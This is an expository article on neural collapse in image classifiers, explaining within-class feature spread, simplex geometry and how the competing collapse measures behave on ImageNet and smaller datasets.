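# Neural collapse and whether within-class feature spread vanishes on ImageNet

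## Image classifiers, their features and ImageNet

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern in image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported that if training continues long after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training images, the vectors it computes for images of the same class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. On small datasets, the spread within each class nearly vanishes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, give a typical spread of about a third of the length of the class average, compared with less than a thousandth for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

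### From image to label

A classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of numbers (150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels), and returns one of C class labels. In a deep network it helps to cut this computation in two. All the layers except the last one together compute a function h(x), whose output is a vector of p numbers, the last-layer features. The last layer is a linear classifier. It multiplies the features by a matrix W, which has one row per class, and adds a vector b:

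scores = W h(x) + b

The class with the highest score becomes the label.

A linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries through the p-dimensional space of features. If a network labels all its training images correctly, its feature map must have moved the classes to places where flat boundaries separate them. A class does not have to be compact to be labeled correctly. Its features could lie in a long streak on the correct side of every boundary, so researchers have to measure whether they shrink to a point.

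Most of the evidence comes from two families of network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a convolutional network (it slides small filters across the image) in which shortcut connections add each block's input to its output. Just before the classifier, the network averages each filter's response over all positions in the image. The resulting feature vector has length 512 in the versions with 18 and 34 layers, 2,048 in those with 50, 101 and 152, and 64 in the small ResNets that He and colleagues built for CIFAR-10. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It processes an extra learned token alongside the patches, and that token's final state is the feature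 vector, with length 768, 1,024 or 1,280 in the Base, Large and Huge versions.

Most of a network's parameters are in h. *MAPS* (2026), a paper that probes standard vision networks, lists 25.6 million parameters for a ResNet-50, of which only about 2 million are in W and b. The number of feature dimensions also limits the geometry, because a thousand vectors of equal length need at least 999 dimensions to have the same largest possible angle between every pair. A ResNet-50 has enough feature dimensions for this, but a ResNet-18 or a Base vision transformer has too few.

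### Training

Training adjusts W, b and the parameters of h to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. The classifier gives each class a probability equal to e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. The cross-entropy loss for an image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of its correct class. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 points, its probability is 0.88, and the loss is still 0.127 even though the predicted label is right.

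Stochastic gradient descent draws a small random batch of training images, computes how to change each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, takes a short step in that direction and repeats. One pass through all the training images is an epoch. On ImageNet, He and colleagues used batches of 256 images and up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 epochs.

Most recipes also use weight decay and data augmentation. Weight decay is a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so that every step also moves each weight slightly towards zero. With He and colleagues' penalty of 0.0001 and initial step size of 0.1, this shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000 per step, which adds up over hundreds of thousands of steps. Data augmentation alters the training images at random each time they are used. He and colleagues rescaled each photograph, cut a random window out of it or its mirror image, and shifted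 the colours. A photograph then has many feature vectors, one for each altered version. Papyan and colleagues used weight decay but no augmentation, so each training image in their experiments had only one feature vector.

A network can memorise its training images and still fail on new ones, so researchers measure accuracy on separate test images held back from training. Neural collapse is primarily a claim about the training images. A class's features may cluster tightly for training images but spread out for test images.

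### Class means and covariances

The class mean μ_c is the average of the last-layer features of all training images of class c, and the global mean μ_G is the average of the class means. In a ResNet the features cannot be negative, because the final operation before averaging sets negative values to zero. The class means therefore have no negative entries either, and they share a large common part. Subtracting μ_G removes this part and leaves the centred class means, μ_c − μ_G, which describe how the classes differ.

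Papyan and colleagues describe the scatter of the features with three covariance matrices, each of size p by p:

- within classes: Σ_W = average over all images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ
- between classes: Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ
- in total: Σ_T = average over all images of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ

When every class has the same number of images, Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W. Each deviation from the global mean is the sum of two parts, h − μ_G = (h − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ_G). Multiplying out and averaging gives Σ_W, Σ_B and cross terms that average to zero, because deviations from a class mean sum to zero within the class.

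A small case shows the matrices at work. Take two classes with two images each and features of length 2. The cats have features (5, 1) and (3, 1), the dogs (0, 2) and (0, 0). The class means are (4, 1) and (0, 1), and the global mean is (2, 1). All off-diagonal entries turn out to be zero, and the diagonals are:

| Matrix | First entry | Second entry | Sum (trace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ_W | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
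| Σ_B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Σ_T | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The trace of Σ_W is the average squared distance between an image's features and its class mean, here 1. The matrix also records the direction of the spread. The two cats differ along the line that joins the class means, and enough scatter in that direction would cause cats to be confused with dogs. The two dogs differ at right angles to that line, where scatter does no harm. If training moved both cats to (4, 1) and both dogs to (0, 1), Σ_W would be zero and Σ_T would equal Σ_B. Because Σ_W averages over classes, it cannot show whether some classes are more spread out than others. One tight class and one loose class can give the same matrix as two classes with moderate spread.

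### The datasets

MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has broad classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. "ImageNet" here means the 1,000-class subset used in the annual recognition contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This subset has 1,281,167 training images.

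| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Test images per class | ResNet accuracy, Papyan and colleagues | Vision transformer accuracy, Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | about 6,000 | about 1,000 | 99.71% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 89.44% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 66.21% | 94.55% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 | 100, plus 50 for validation | 64.45% | 88.55% |

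The models in the two accuracy columns were trained very differently. Papyan and colleagues trained theirs from scratch without augmentation, and on ImageNet they used only 600 images per class to keep the classes equal in size. The transformer was first trained on 303 million other images. Accuracy is lowest on ImageNet in both columns. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) note in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the organisers never published the test labels, so researchers usually report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images instead.

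ImageNet is difficult partly because of its size and partly because some of its classes are hard to tell apart. The contest organisers included 120 breeds of dog to test fine distinctions. Other classes overlap unintentionally. Kisel and colleagues point out that "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes although the words now mean the same thing. The class "tiger cat" mixes striped house cats, South American wild cats and actual tigers. When the researchers ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, over the training images of that class, it labelled nearly a quarter of them as tigers and 57% as tabbies, which are both separate ImageNet classes.

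Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the entire validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. The organisers had drawn validation and test images at random from one pool, so a stricter reading of the class definitions probably explains much of the gap. The new labels also show that a third of the images contain objects from more than one class. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training images, but the tiger cats suggest that those labels are unreliable too. Where two classes overlap this much, a network can reach zero training error largely by memorising each photograph's label.

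### Training past zero error

Large networks can memorise in this way. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) cites an experiment in which a standard learning algorithm reached 9% training error on ImageNet with completely random labels, while its error on new images was 99.9%. With the real labels, training error can fall almost to zero. The terminal phase is the stretch of training after that point, when the error stays near zero while the loss keeps falling. Papyan and colleagues count it from the epoch when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet, rather than 100%, because mislabelled and inconsistent images sometimes prevent a perfect score.

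Once flat boundaries separate the classes, cross-entropy without weight decay has no minimum at finite weights, so gradient descent keeps lowering the loss in this phase. For the earlier image, whose correct class led by 2 points with a loss of 0.127, doubling W and b doubles all the scores. The lead grows to 4 and the loss drops to 0.018, but no predicted label changes.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this for a linear classifier trained on fixed features without weight decay. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the one with the largest margin, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. After t steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the distance to that direction has typically fallen only in proportion to 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step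 1,000,000, the loss shrinks about a thousandfold while the distance only halves. A classifier can therefore keep changing long after its loss looks negligible. In a deep network, the features also change and weight decay eventually stops the weights from growing, so the theorem is only a rough guide to the terminal phase of training.

Papyan and colleagues compared test accuracy at the first epoch with zero training error and at the last epoch, for three networks on each of seven datasets. Accuracy rose with the extra training in 18 of the 21 cases, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. Robustness to tiny, deliberately misleading changes in the image also improved, mostly during the terminal phase. But two of the three declines in accuracy were on ImageNet, where the ResNet fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and the DenseNet, another convolutional design, fell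 from 65.04% to 62.38%. Only the older VGG network improved there, from 47.26% to 50.12%, so the case for the extra training on ImageNet is weak.

Other evidence is mixed on whether further training helps after a network fits its training data. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) tested flooding, which keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level. The level with the best validation accuracy often still allowed zero training error, which suggests that fitting every label is fine but driving the loss to zero may do harm. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026), however, reports lower test loss from an optimiser that shrinks the weights after fitting the training data. Its experiments used a molecular dataset and synthetic data, not photographs. The two results may be compatible, since flooding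 guards against ever larger scores and the newer optimiser shrinks the weights.

The ImageNet networks in the 2020 experiments also differ from the ones people normally use. Papyan and colleagues' ResNet-152 ended at 64.45% accuracy, while He and colleagues' reached 78.57% with augmentation, the full training set and predictions averaged over ten crops of each image. The two runs processed similar numbers of images, about 180 million and at most 154 million, but Papyan and colleagues' involved more repetition. It used each of 600,000 photographs 300 times unchanged, whereas He and colleagues' used each of 1.28 million at most about 120 times, in a different version nearly every time. Practitioners also tend to stop training when validation accuracy stops rising, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier rarely spends long in the terminal phase, if it gets there at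 all.

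## The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues define neural collapse by four limits that a network approaches as training continues. In the formulas below, M is the matrix whose C columns are the centred class means, w_c is the row of W for class c, and ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product of vectors a and b. Double bars mean the length of a vector or, for a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

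- NC1, variability collapse: Σ_W → 0
- NC2, convergence to a simplex: for every pair of different classes c and c′, ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_c′ − μ_G‖ → 0, and the cosine of the angle between μ_c − μ_G and μ_c′ − μ_G → −1/(C − 1)
- NC3, self-duality: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0
- NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the highest score ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c → the class with the smallest distance ‖h − μ_c‖

NC1 means that every training image's features converge to their class mean. Although Σ_W averages over classes, it can converge to zero only if the spread within every class does, because an average of squared distances is zero only if every distance is zero.

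NC3 is surprising because nothing in the network's design forces the rows of W to agree with the class means. Gradient descent adjusts the rows of W directly, whereas the class means are averages over the features of thousands of images. The two agree only up to a common scale, which dividing by ‖W‖ and ‖M‖ removes. Under NC4, the C class means are enough to predict the network's label for any image from its features, without W or b.

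### The simplex

The standard simplex consists of the columns of the matrix

S = √(C/(C − 1)) · (I − 11ᵀ/C)

Here I is the C-by-C identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones, so every entry of 11ᵀ/C is 1/C. The formula takes C vectors of length 1, one along each axis, subtracts their average from each, and stretches the results back to length 1.

For three classes the stretching factor is √1.5 (about 1.225), and the columns are (0.816, −0.408, −0.408), (−0.408, 0.816, −0.408) and (−0.408, −0.408, 0.816). The inner product of any two is −0.333 − 0.333 + 0.167 = −0.5, which is the cosine of 120 degrees, so the vectors point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. For four classes the first column is (0.866, −0.289, −0.289, −0.289), and the four vectors point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners.

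| Classes | Own entry | Other entries | Cosine | Angle | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.816 | −0.408 | −1/2 | 120° | 2 |
| 4 | 0.866 | −0.289 | −1/3 | 109.5° | 3 |
| 10 | 0.949 | −0.105 | −1/9 | 96.4° | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | −0.001 | −1/999 | 90.06° | 999 |

Papyan and colleagues also count any rescaled or rotated copy of S as a simplex, including a copy in a space with more dimensions. The definition has to allow these copies because a network's feature space has p dimensions, not C, and nothing in training favors a particular orientation.

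The angle is the largest that C vectors can all have with one another. If the vectors have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1) × cosine. A squared length cannot be negative, so the cosine cannot be lower than −1/(C − 1), and it reaches this value exactly when the vectors sum to zero. Centred class means always sum to zero, because centring subtracts their average, so their cosine must be −1/(C − 1) once their lengths and angles are equal. Experiments therefore have to check whether training makes the lengths and angles equal.

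Because the vectors sum to zero, each is minus the sum of the others, so the simplex fits into C − 1 dimensions. It cannot fit into fewer, because the number of dimensions the vectors occupy equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues of their matrix of inner products. That matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1/(C − 1) elsewhere. Its eigenvalue for the vector of ones is zero, and the other C − 1 eigenvalues all equal C/(C − 1). The need for C − 1 dimensions is why a ResNet-18 has too few features to satisfy NC2 exactly on ImageNet.

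With 1,000 classes, the simplex is also hard to distinguish from a set of perpendicular vectors, because the cosine between each pair should be −1/999. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the feature length of a ResNet-50, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, which is close to that. Finding nearly right angles between ImageNet classes is therefore weak evidence for a simplex. The same measurement is more informative with ten classes, where the cosine should be −0.11 for every pair.

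### How NC1 and NC2 lead to NC3 and NC4

The four properties are not independent. Papyan and colleagues prove that a network with NC1 and NC2 must also have NC3 and NC4, provided that its last layer is the best possible one for its features. They start from a result that Webb and Lowe published in 1990. Hold the features fixed, and choose W and b to minimise the mean squared error between the scores and the targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The best choice is then

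W = (1/C) Mᵀ Σ_T†

b = (1/C) 1 − (1/C) Mᵀ Σ_T† μ_G

The dagger stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and ignores the rest. From here the proof takes five steps:

1. By NC1, Σ_W = 0, so Σ_T equals Σ_B, which by definition is (1/C) M Mᵀ.
2. Inserting this into the formula for W gives W = Mᵀ (M Mᵀ)†, which simplifies to M†, the pseudoinverse of M itself.
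3. By NC2, M stretches all C − 1 directions that matter by the same factor. The pseudoinverse of such a matrix is a multiple of its transpose, so W = α Mᵀ for some positive number α. Each row w_c is α times the centred mean of its class, which is NC3.
4. The same substitution in b turns the score of class c into α⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + 1/C.
5. The squared distance from h to a class mean is ‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖². The first term is the same for every class, and by NC2 so is the last. The class with the highest score is therefore the class with the nearest mean, which is NC4.

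We can check this with the cats and dogs from the earlier example. After collapse, both cats have features (4, 1) and both dogs have features (0, 1), so the centred means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). NC2 holds automatically for two classes of equal size. The formulas give weights of (0.25, 0) for cats and (−0.25, 0) for dogs, with biases of 0 and 1. A cat then scores 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and a dog scores 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The boundary is where the first coordinate equals 2, halfway between the class means.

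In a network whose features cannot be negative, μ_G is far from zero and would add a different amount to each class's score. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) describes how the bias b compensates for this, so that only the centred part of the features affects the decision.

Without NC1, the argument fails at its first step because Σ_T also includes Σ_W. The best classifier then gives less weight to directions in which the classes scatter widely. The rows of W still line up with the class means if the scatter is equal in all directions, but generally not if it is larger in some directions than in others. A dataset on which the spread persists could still show NC3 and NC4, but they would not follow from this theorem.

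Webb and Lowe's formula applies to squared error, but these networks minimise cross-entropy, so Papyan and colleagues use Soudry and colleagues' theorem about the classifier with the largest margin. This classifier has the smallest weights for which the correct class leads every other class by at least 1 on every training image. Once the features have collapsed, all images of a class impose the same conditions, so only C(C − 1) distinct conditions remain, one for each ordered pair of classes. Any part of w_c outside the space spanned by the centred class means makes the weights larger without helping to meet a condition, so the smallest weights have no such part. Averaging the remaining conditions gives a single inequality. The smallest weights that satisfy it are proportional to Mᵀ, and they also meet each original condition exactly. This gives NC3, and NC4 follows from it as before.

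### The simplex as a code

The proof takes NC2 as given. To explain why the class means should form a simplex at all, Papyan and colleagues borrow a problem from communication theory. A sender picks one of C code words at random and transmits it over a noisy channel. The receiver observes

h = μ_c + z

where z is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and uses a linear classifier to work out which word it was. Code words may have length 1 at most, much as a transmitter has limited power. The code words play the part of the class means, and the noise that of the within-class spread.

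The probability of an error falls extremely fast as σ shrinks, so the theorem compares codes by the rate of the fall. This rate is the error exponent

β = −lim σ² log P(error), as σ → 0

and a larger β means fewer errors. The best possible value is C/(4(C − 1)), and only the simplex and its rotations reach it.

If two code words are a distance d apart, the noise causes a mistake when it carries the signal more than d/2 towards the wrong one, which happens with a probability of roughly e^(−d²/(8σ²)). As σ shrinks, the closest pair accounts for nearly all errors. Papyan and colleagues therefore bound the exponent by one eighth of the smallest squared distance, and the best code makes this distance as large as possible. The squared distances over all pairs add up to C times the sum of the squared lengths, minus the squared length of the sum of all code words, which is at most C². Since there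 are C(C − 1)/2 pairs, the average squared distance is at most 2C/(C − 1), and the smallest cannot exceed the average. The exponent is therefore at most one eighth of this, or C/(4(C − 1)). A code reaches this bound only if all distances are equal, all code words have length 1 and their sum is zero, and only a simplex meets these conditions.

The simplex's advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows. Perpendicular code words of length 1 have a squared distance of 2 and an exponent of 0.25. With three classes, the simplex raises the exponent to 0.375, an increase of 50%. With 1,000 classes, the exponent rises only to 0.25025, an increase of about 0.1%. The theorem therefore gives only a very slight reason to prefer a simplex to perpendicular class means on ImageNet.

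Papyan and colleagues describe NC2, NC3 and NC4 as "derivable consequences" of variability collapse, and the derivation runs only in that direction. They let σ go to zero because they had observed the spread shrinking, so the theorem doesn't explain why it shrinks. They also give every class the same noise. If some classes were noisier, equal distances would no longer be best, because two noisy classes would need more room between them than two quiet ones. The theorem identifies the features an ideal designer would choose, and Papyan and colleagues leave it to future research to explain why gradient descent should arrive at the same design. Later theorists took up both that question and the question of why the spread shrinks.

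### The 2020 experiments

Papyan and colleagues made these observations on seven datasets. Besides ImageNet and the three smaller datasets already described, they used FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), SVHN (digits cropped from photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, with 500 training images per class). They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on each dataset without data augmentation, and chose the depth of each network by trial and error to suit the difficulty of the dataset. They trimmed MNIST and SVHN so that all classes had the same number of images.

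On the six smaller datasets, they trained every network for 350 epochs with each of 25 initial step sizes, cutting the step size tenfold after one third of the run and again after two thirds. This produced 450 models, and 30 more for ImageNet brought the total to 480. For each pair of dataset and network, they reported only the model with the best test accuracy in the last epoch, so the published curves come from 21 models.

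At selected epochs they passed all training images through the network, computed the class means and covariances, and tracked these quantities:

| Property | Quantity that should approach zero |
|---|---|
| NC1 | Collapse ratio, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C |
| NC2, equal lengths | Standard deviation of the lengths of the centred class means, divided by their average |
| NC2, equal angles | Standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of classes |
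| NC2, largest angle | Average distance of the cosines from −1/(C − 1) |
| NC3 | Squared distance between Wᵀ and M after scaling both to length 1 |
| NC4 | Share of test images on which the network and the nearest class mean disagree |

They also computed the three NC2 quantities for the rows of W. On the six smaller datasets, all the quantities fell during training for all three architectures, and the collapse ratio kept falling well after the networks stopped making training errors. Papyan and colleagues judged from the curves that the spread had become negligible, but they set no threshold for how small the ratio had to be. NC4 is the only measurement in the table that uses test images. It shows that the nearest-mean rule also describes the network's decisions on new images, whether or not those decisions are correct.

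Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, repeated the NC1 measurements on five of the six smaller datasets, leaving out CIFAR-100. They trained each network for 80,000 steps, until its loss was close to zero. They measured spread as the average squared distance between features and their class mean, divided by the average squared length of the centred class means. The spread on the training images collapsed in many runs but stayed clearly above zero in some runs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, so even on small datasets the collapse is not universal within a realistic training time.

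### Claims about accuracy and robustness

Papyan and colleagues went further than describing a pattern. They wrote that the geometry "confers important benefits, including better generalization performance, better robustness, and better interpretability", and suggested that it may explain why training far beyond zero error works so well. Their evidence on accuracy is the median gain of about 0.35 percentage points between the first epoch with zero training error and the last. On the six smaller datasets the changes were:

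| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |

Seventeen of the 18 changes in accuracy are positive, which is unlikely to be chance. But many are tiny, such as a gain of 0.05 points on CIFAR-10, which is five images out of 10,000. Choosing the models by their accuracy in the last epoch also biases the comparison towards late gains, and the cuts in step size may have raised accuracy by themselves. The table therefore shows that longer training usually helped a little, but not that the collapse was the cause.

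Hui and colleagues dispute that link, pointing out that a network could collapse perfectly on its training images and still label new ones at random. They defined two versions of collapse for test images. In strong test collapse, every new image lands on the point of its correct class. This is impossible in practice, because it would have to hold for training sets of any size, and a network trained on ten images would then label everything as well as the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse only requires every new image to land on one of the C points, perhaps the wrong one. They found neither. When they trained a ResNet-18 on 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, larger training sets gave less spread on test images but more on training images. The network that generalised best was the least collapsed on its own training data, at least when they stopped training.

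AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview with the 2020 study's researchers, reports that collapse did occur on test data, "but at a much slower rate". The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the spread on test images can shrink during training and still level off above zero. Hui and colleagues note that any network whose test accuracy improves must reduce this spread somewhat. The interview also describes the implications for generalisation as future work, which is more cautious than the 2020 paper.

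A more direct test is to interfere with the collapse and see whether accuracy falls. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that kept the features of each class from clustering tightly. Validation accuracy stayed the same. They also trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, a task on which networks can memorise the training examples long before they answer new ones correctly. The features began to cluster while the network was still only memorising. The CIFAR-10 result refutes the idea that good generalisation requires collapse, though collapse may still help in some settings.

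To measure robustness, Papyan and colleagues took 100 test images for each dataset and network and used DeepFool to search for the smallest change that would alter the predicted label. They divided the size of this change by the size of the image. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. A mean ten times the median indicates that a few networks improved far more than the typical one, which improved only slightly. They argue on theoretical grounds that the simplex treats all directions between classes equally, so the last layer does not amplify noise in some directions more than in others.

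This argument covers only the last layer. Large distances between class means give little protection if the earlier layers turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large movement of the features. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found this in networks trained for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, in the direction that increased the loss. Such changes can reduce the accuracy of a normally trained network to zero, and the altered training images showed neither variability collapse nor a simplex. When the researchers aimed the changes at a particular wrong class, the features moved almost exactly to the mean of that class, while the geometry of the class means stayed intact.

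Su and colleagues then trained networks on such altered images, which is the standard way to make them robust. These networks formed a simplex for the original images and the same simplex for the altered ones, though with more spread around the corners. Networks trained with TRADES, another robust training method, fitted the training data equally well and resisted attacks with much less collapse. Normally trained networks, by contrast, can collapse and still be easy to fool.

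## What it means for the spread to vanish

NC1 is the claim that Σ_W tends to zero, but the size of Σ_W means little on its own. If a network halves all its features and doubles W, every score stays the same while Σ_W shrinks to a quarter. Researchers therefore compare the spread within classes with the distances between the class means, or with the lengths of those means. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) points out, however, that NC1 alone concerns only the average variance within classes. The variance relative to the distances between classes is sure to vanish only if the class means also stay apart, as they do under NC2.

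Whether the spread vanishes in a particular network depends on which comparison researchers choose, whether they use training images or new ones, and what they mean by "vanishes". The word can mean that the spread falls, that it is small when training stops, or that it would approach zero if training continued forever.

### Four measures and one example

Let v_c be the average squared distance between the features of class c and their class mean. Four measures are common:

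- collapse ratio: Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C
- trace ratio: Tr Σ_W / Tr Σ_B
- class-distance normalised variance: (v_i + v_j) / (2‖μ_i − μ_j‖²), averaged over all pairs of classes i and j
- relative spread: √v_c / ‖μ_c‖, averaged over all classes

Papyan and colleagues took the collapse ratio from multivariate statistics, where it is an inverse signal-to-noise ratio with Σ_B as the signal and Σ_W as the noise. Multiplying by the pseudoinverse of Σ_B rotates and rescales the noise, which makes values from different epochs comparable.

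The trace ratio compares only the total amounts of spread. Hui and colleagues used it in their experiments, and *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) adopts it as the definition of NC1. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, introduced the class-distance normalised variance, which simplifies proofs because it treats two classes at a time. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) recommends it for features with many dimensions because the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas the collapse ratio requires the pseudoinverse of a p-by-p matrix.

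Zhu and colleagues report the relative spread. Unlike the other three measures, it uses the uncentred class mean, and it compares lengths rather than squared lengths. Zhu and colleagues also number the properties differently and call variability collapse NC2.

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Take two classes with means (10, 1) and (10, −1), and let the covariance within each class be diag(0.5, 0.5), the matrix with 0.5 twice on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then v_c is 1 for both classes. The global mean is (10, 0), the centred class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and Σ_B is diag(0, 1), which is its own pseudoinverse. This gives:

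- collapse ratio: (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1)/2 = 0.25
- trace ratio: 1/1 = 1
- class-distance normalised variance: (1 + 1)/(2 × 4) = 0.25
- relative spread: 1/√101 ≈ 0.10

For the same features, the spread is as large as the separation between classes by one measure and a tenth of the class mean's length by another. The next table shows the effect of changing the direction of the scatter while keeping its total amount the same, and then of moving the class means.

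| Measure | diag(0.5, 0.5) | diag(1, 0) | diag(0, 1) | diag(0.5, 0.5), means at (0, 1) and (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse ratio | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Trace ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class-distance normalised variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Relative spread | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

With diag(1, 0), all the scatter runs along the first axis, where the class means do not differ, so each class is a streak rather than a point. The collapse ratio is still exactly 0, because the pseudoinverse of Σ_B is zero outside the span of the centred class means (the points reachable by adding multiples of them). A collapse ratio near zero therefore shows only that the spread has vanished within the span, not that NC1 holds as Papyan and colleagues stated it. The trace ratios that Hui and colleagues measured are better evidence for that stronger claim, since they cover all directions.

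With diag(0, 1), the streaks lie along the line joining the class means. This is the worst direction for a classifier, and the collapse ratio doubles.

Removing the common part of the class means, as in the last column, raises the relative spread tenfold. No decision has to change, because the bias b can compensate. Features that cannot be negative share a large common part, which makes their relative spread look small. This helps explain how ImageNet can have a relative spread of about a third and also a collapse ratio above 1, the level that Zhu and colleagues read off the 2020 curves.

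### Scatter outside the span of the class means

If the class means form an exact simplex, two formulas connect the measures. Let f be the share of the total spread that lies within the span of the centred class means. Then

collapse ratio = (C − 1)/C × f × trace ratio

class-distance normalised variance = (C − 1)/(2C) × trace ratio

The first formula holds because Σ_B then has C − 1 equal nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to Tr Σ_B. Its pseudoinverse therefore multiplies all spread within the span by (C − 1)/Tr Σ_B, and dividing the result by C gives the collapse ratio. In the example, C is 2 and f is 0.5 at first, which gives 0.25 again.

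The number of classes affects f, because the centred class means span at most C − 1 dimensions. That is 9 of 512 dimensions in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and 999 of 2,048 in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If both networks had a trace ratio of 1 and equal scatter in all directions, the collapse ratio would be 0.016 for CIFAR-10 and 0.49 for ImageNet, a thirtyfold difference due entirely to the number of dimensions. Real scatter is not equal in all directions, so the true effect may be smaller or larger, but it makes collapse ratios hard to compare between datasets. This effect cannot explain the whole contrast between small datasets and ImageNet, because the relative spread, which covers all directions, is still more than 400 times larger on ImageNet than on MNIST.

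The usual training loss does not force the scatter outside the span to shrink. Xu and Liu (2023) prove this with a simple construction in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*. If there are more feature dimensions than classes, some direction v satisfies Wv = 0 and so has no effect on the scores. Moving the features of one image from each class a distance λ along v leaves the scores and the loss unchanged, even with weight decay on the last layer. Every class mean shifts by the same amount, so Σ_B does not change, but Σ_W grows without limit as λ increases. Only a penalty on the features rules this out, and theories that predict full collapse often include one.

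A real network cannot move one image's features at will, so the construction only shows that such scatter is possible. Xu and Liu also looked for it in practice. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the part of the spread within the span fell steadily during training, while the part outside it kept growing. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three recipes, all of which reached at least 92.1% test accuracy. The collapse ratio fell in all three runs, but the trace ratio showed no consistent trend. So even on a small dataset, whether the spread appears to vanish can depend on the measure used.

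Small vision transformers avoid this difficulty. The two that Xu and Liu trained on ImageNet have 192 and 384 feature dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, so the class means can span the whole space, leaving no scatter outside their span. All the measures fell during training.

Xu and Liu conclude that a measure which reaches its minimum only at full collapse is too strict for practical use. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar argument about networks with many more feature dimensions than classes, where the plain within-class variance counts scatter that does not affect the classifier's output. This is a good reason to prefer the collapse ratio for predicting the classifier's decisions, but not for testing whether all images of a class end up with the same features. Scatter outside the span can still distinguish one photograph of a cat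 from another, and a new classifier trained on the same features could use it.

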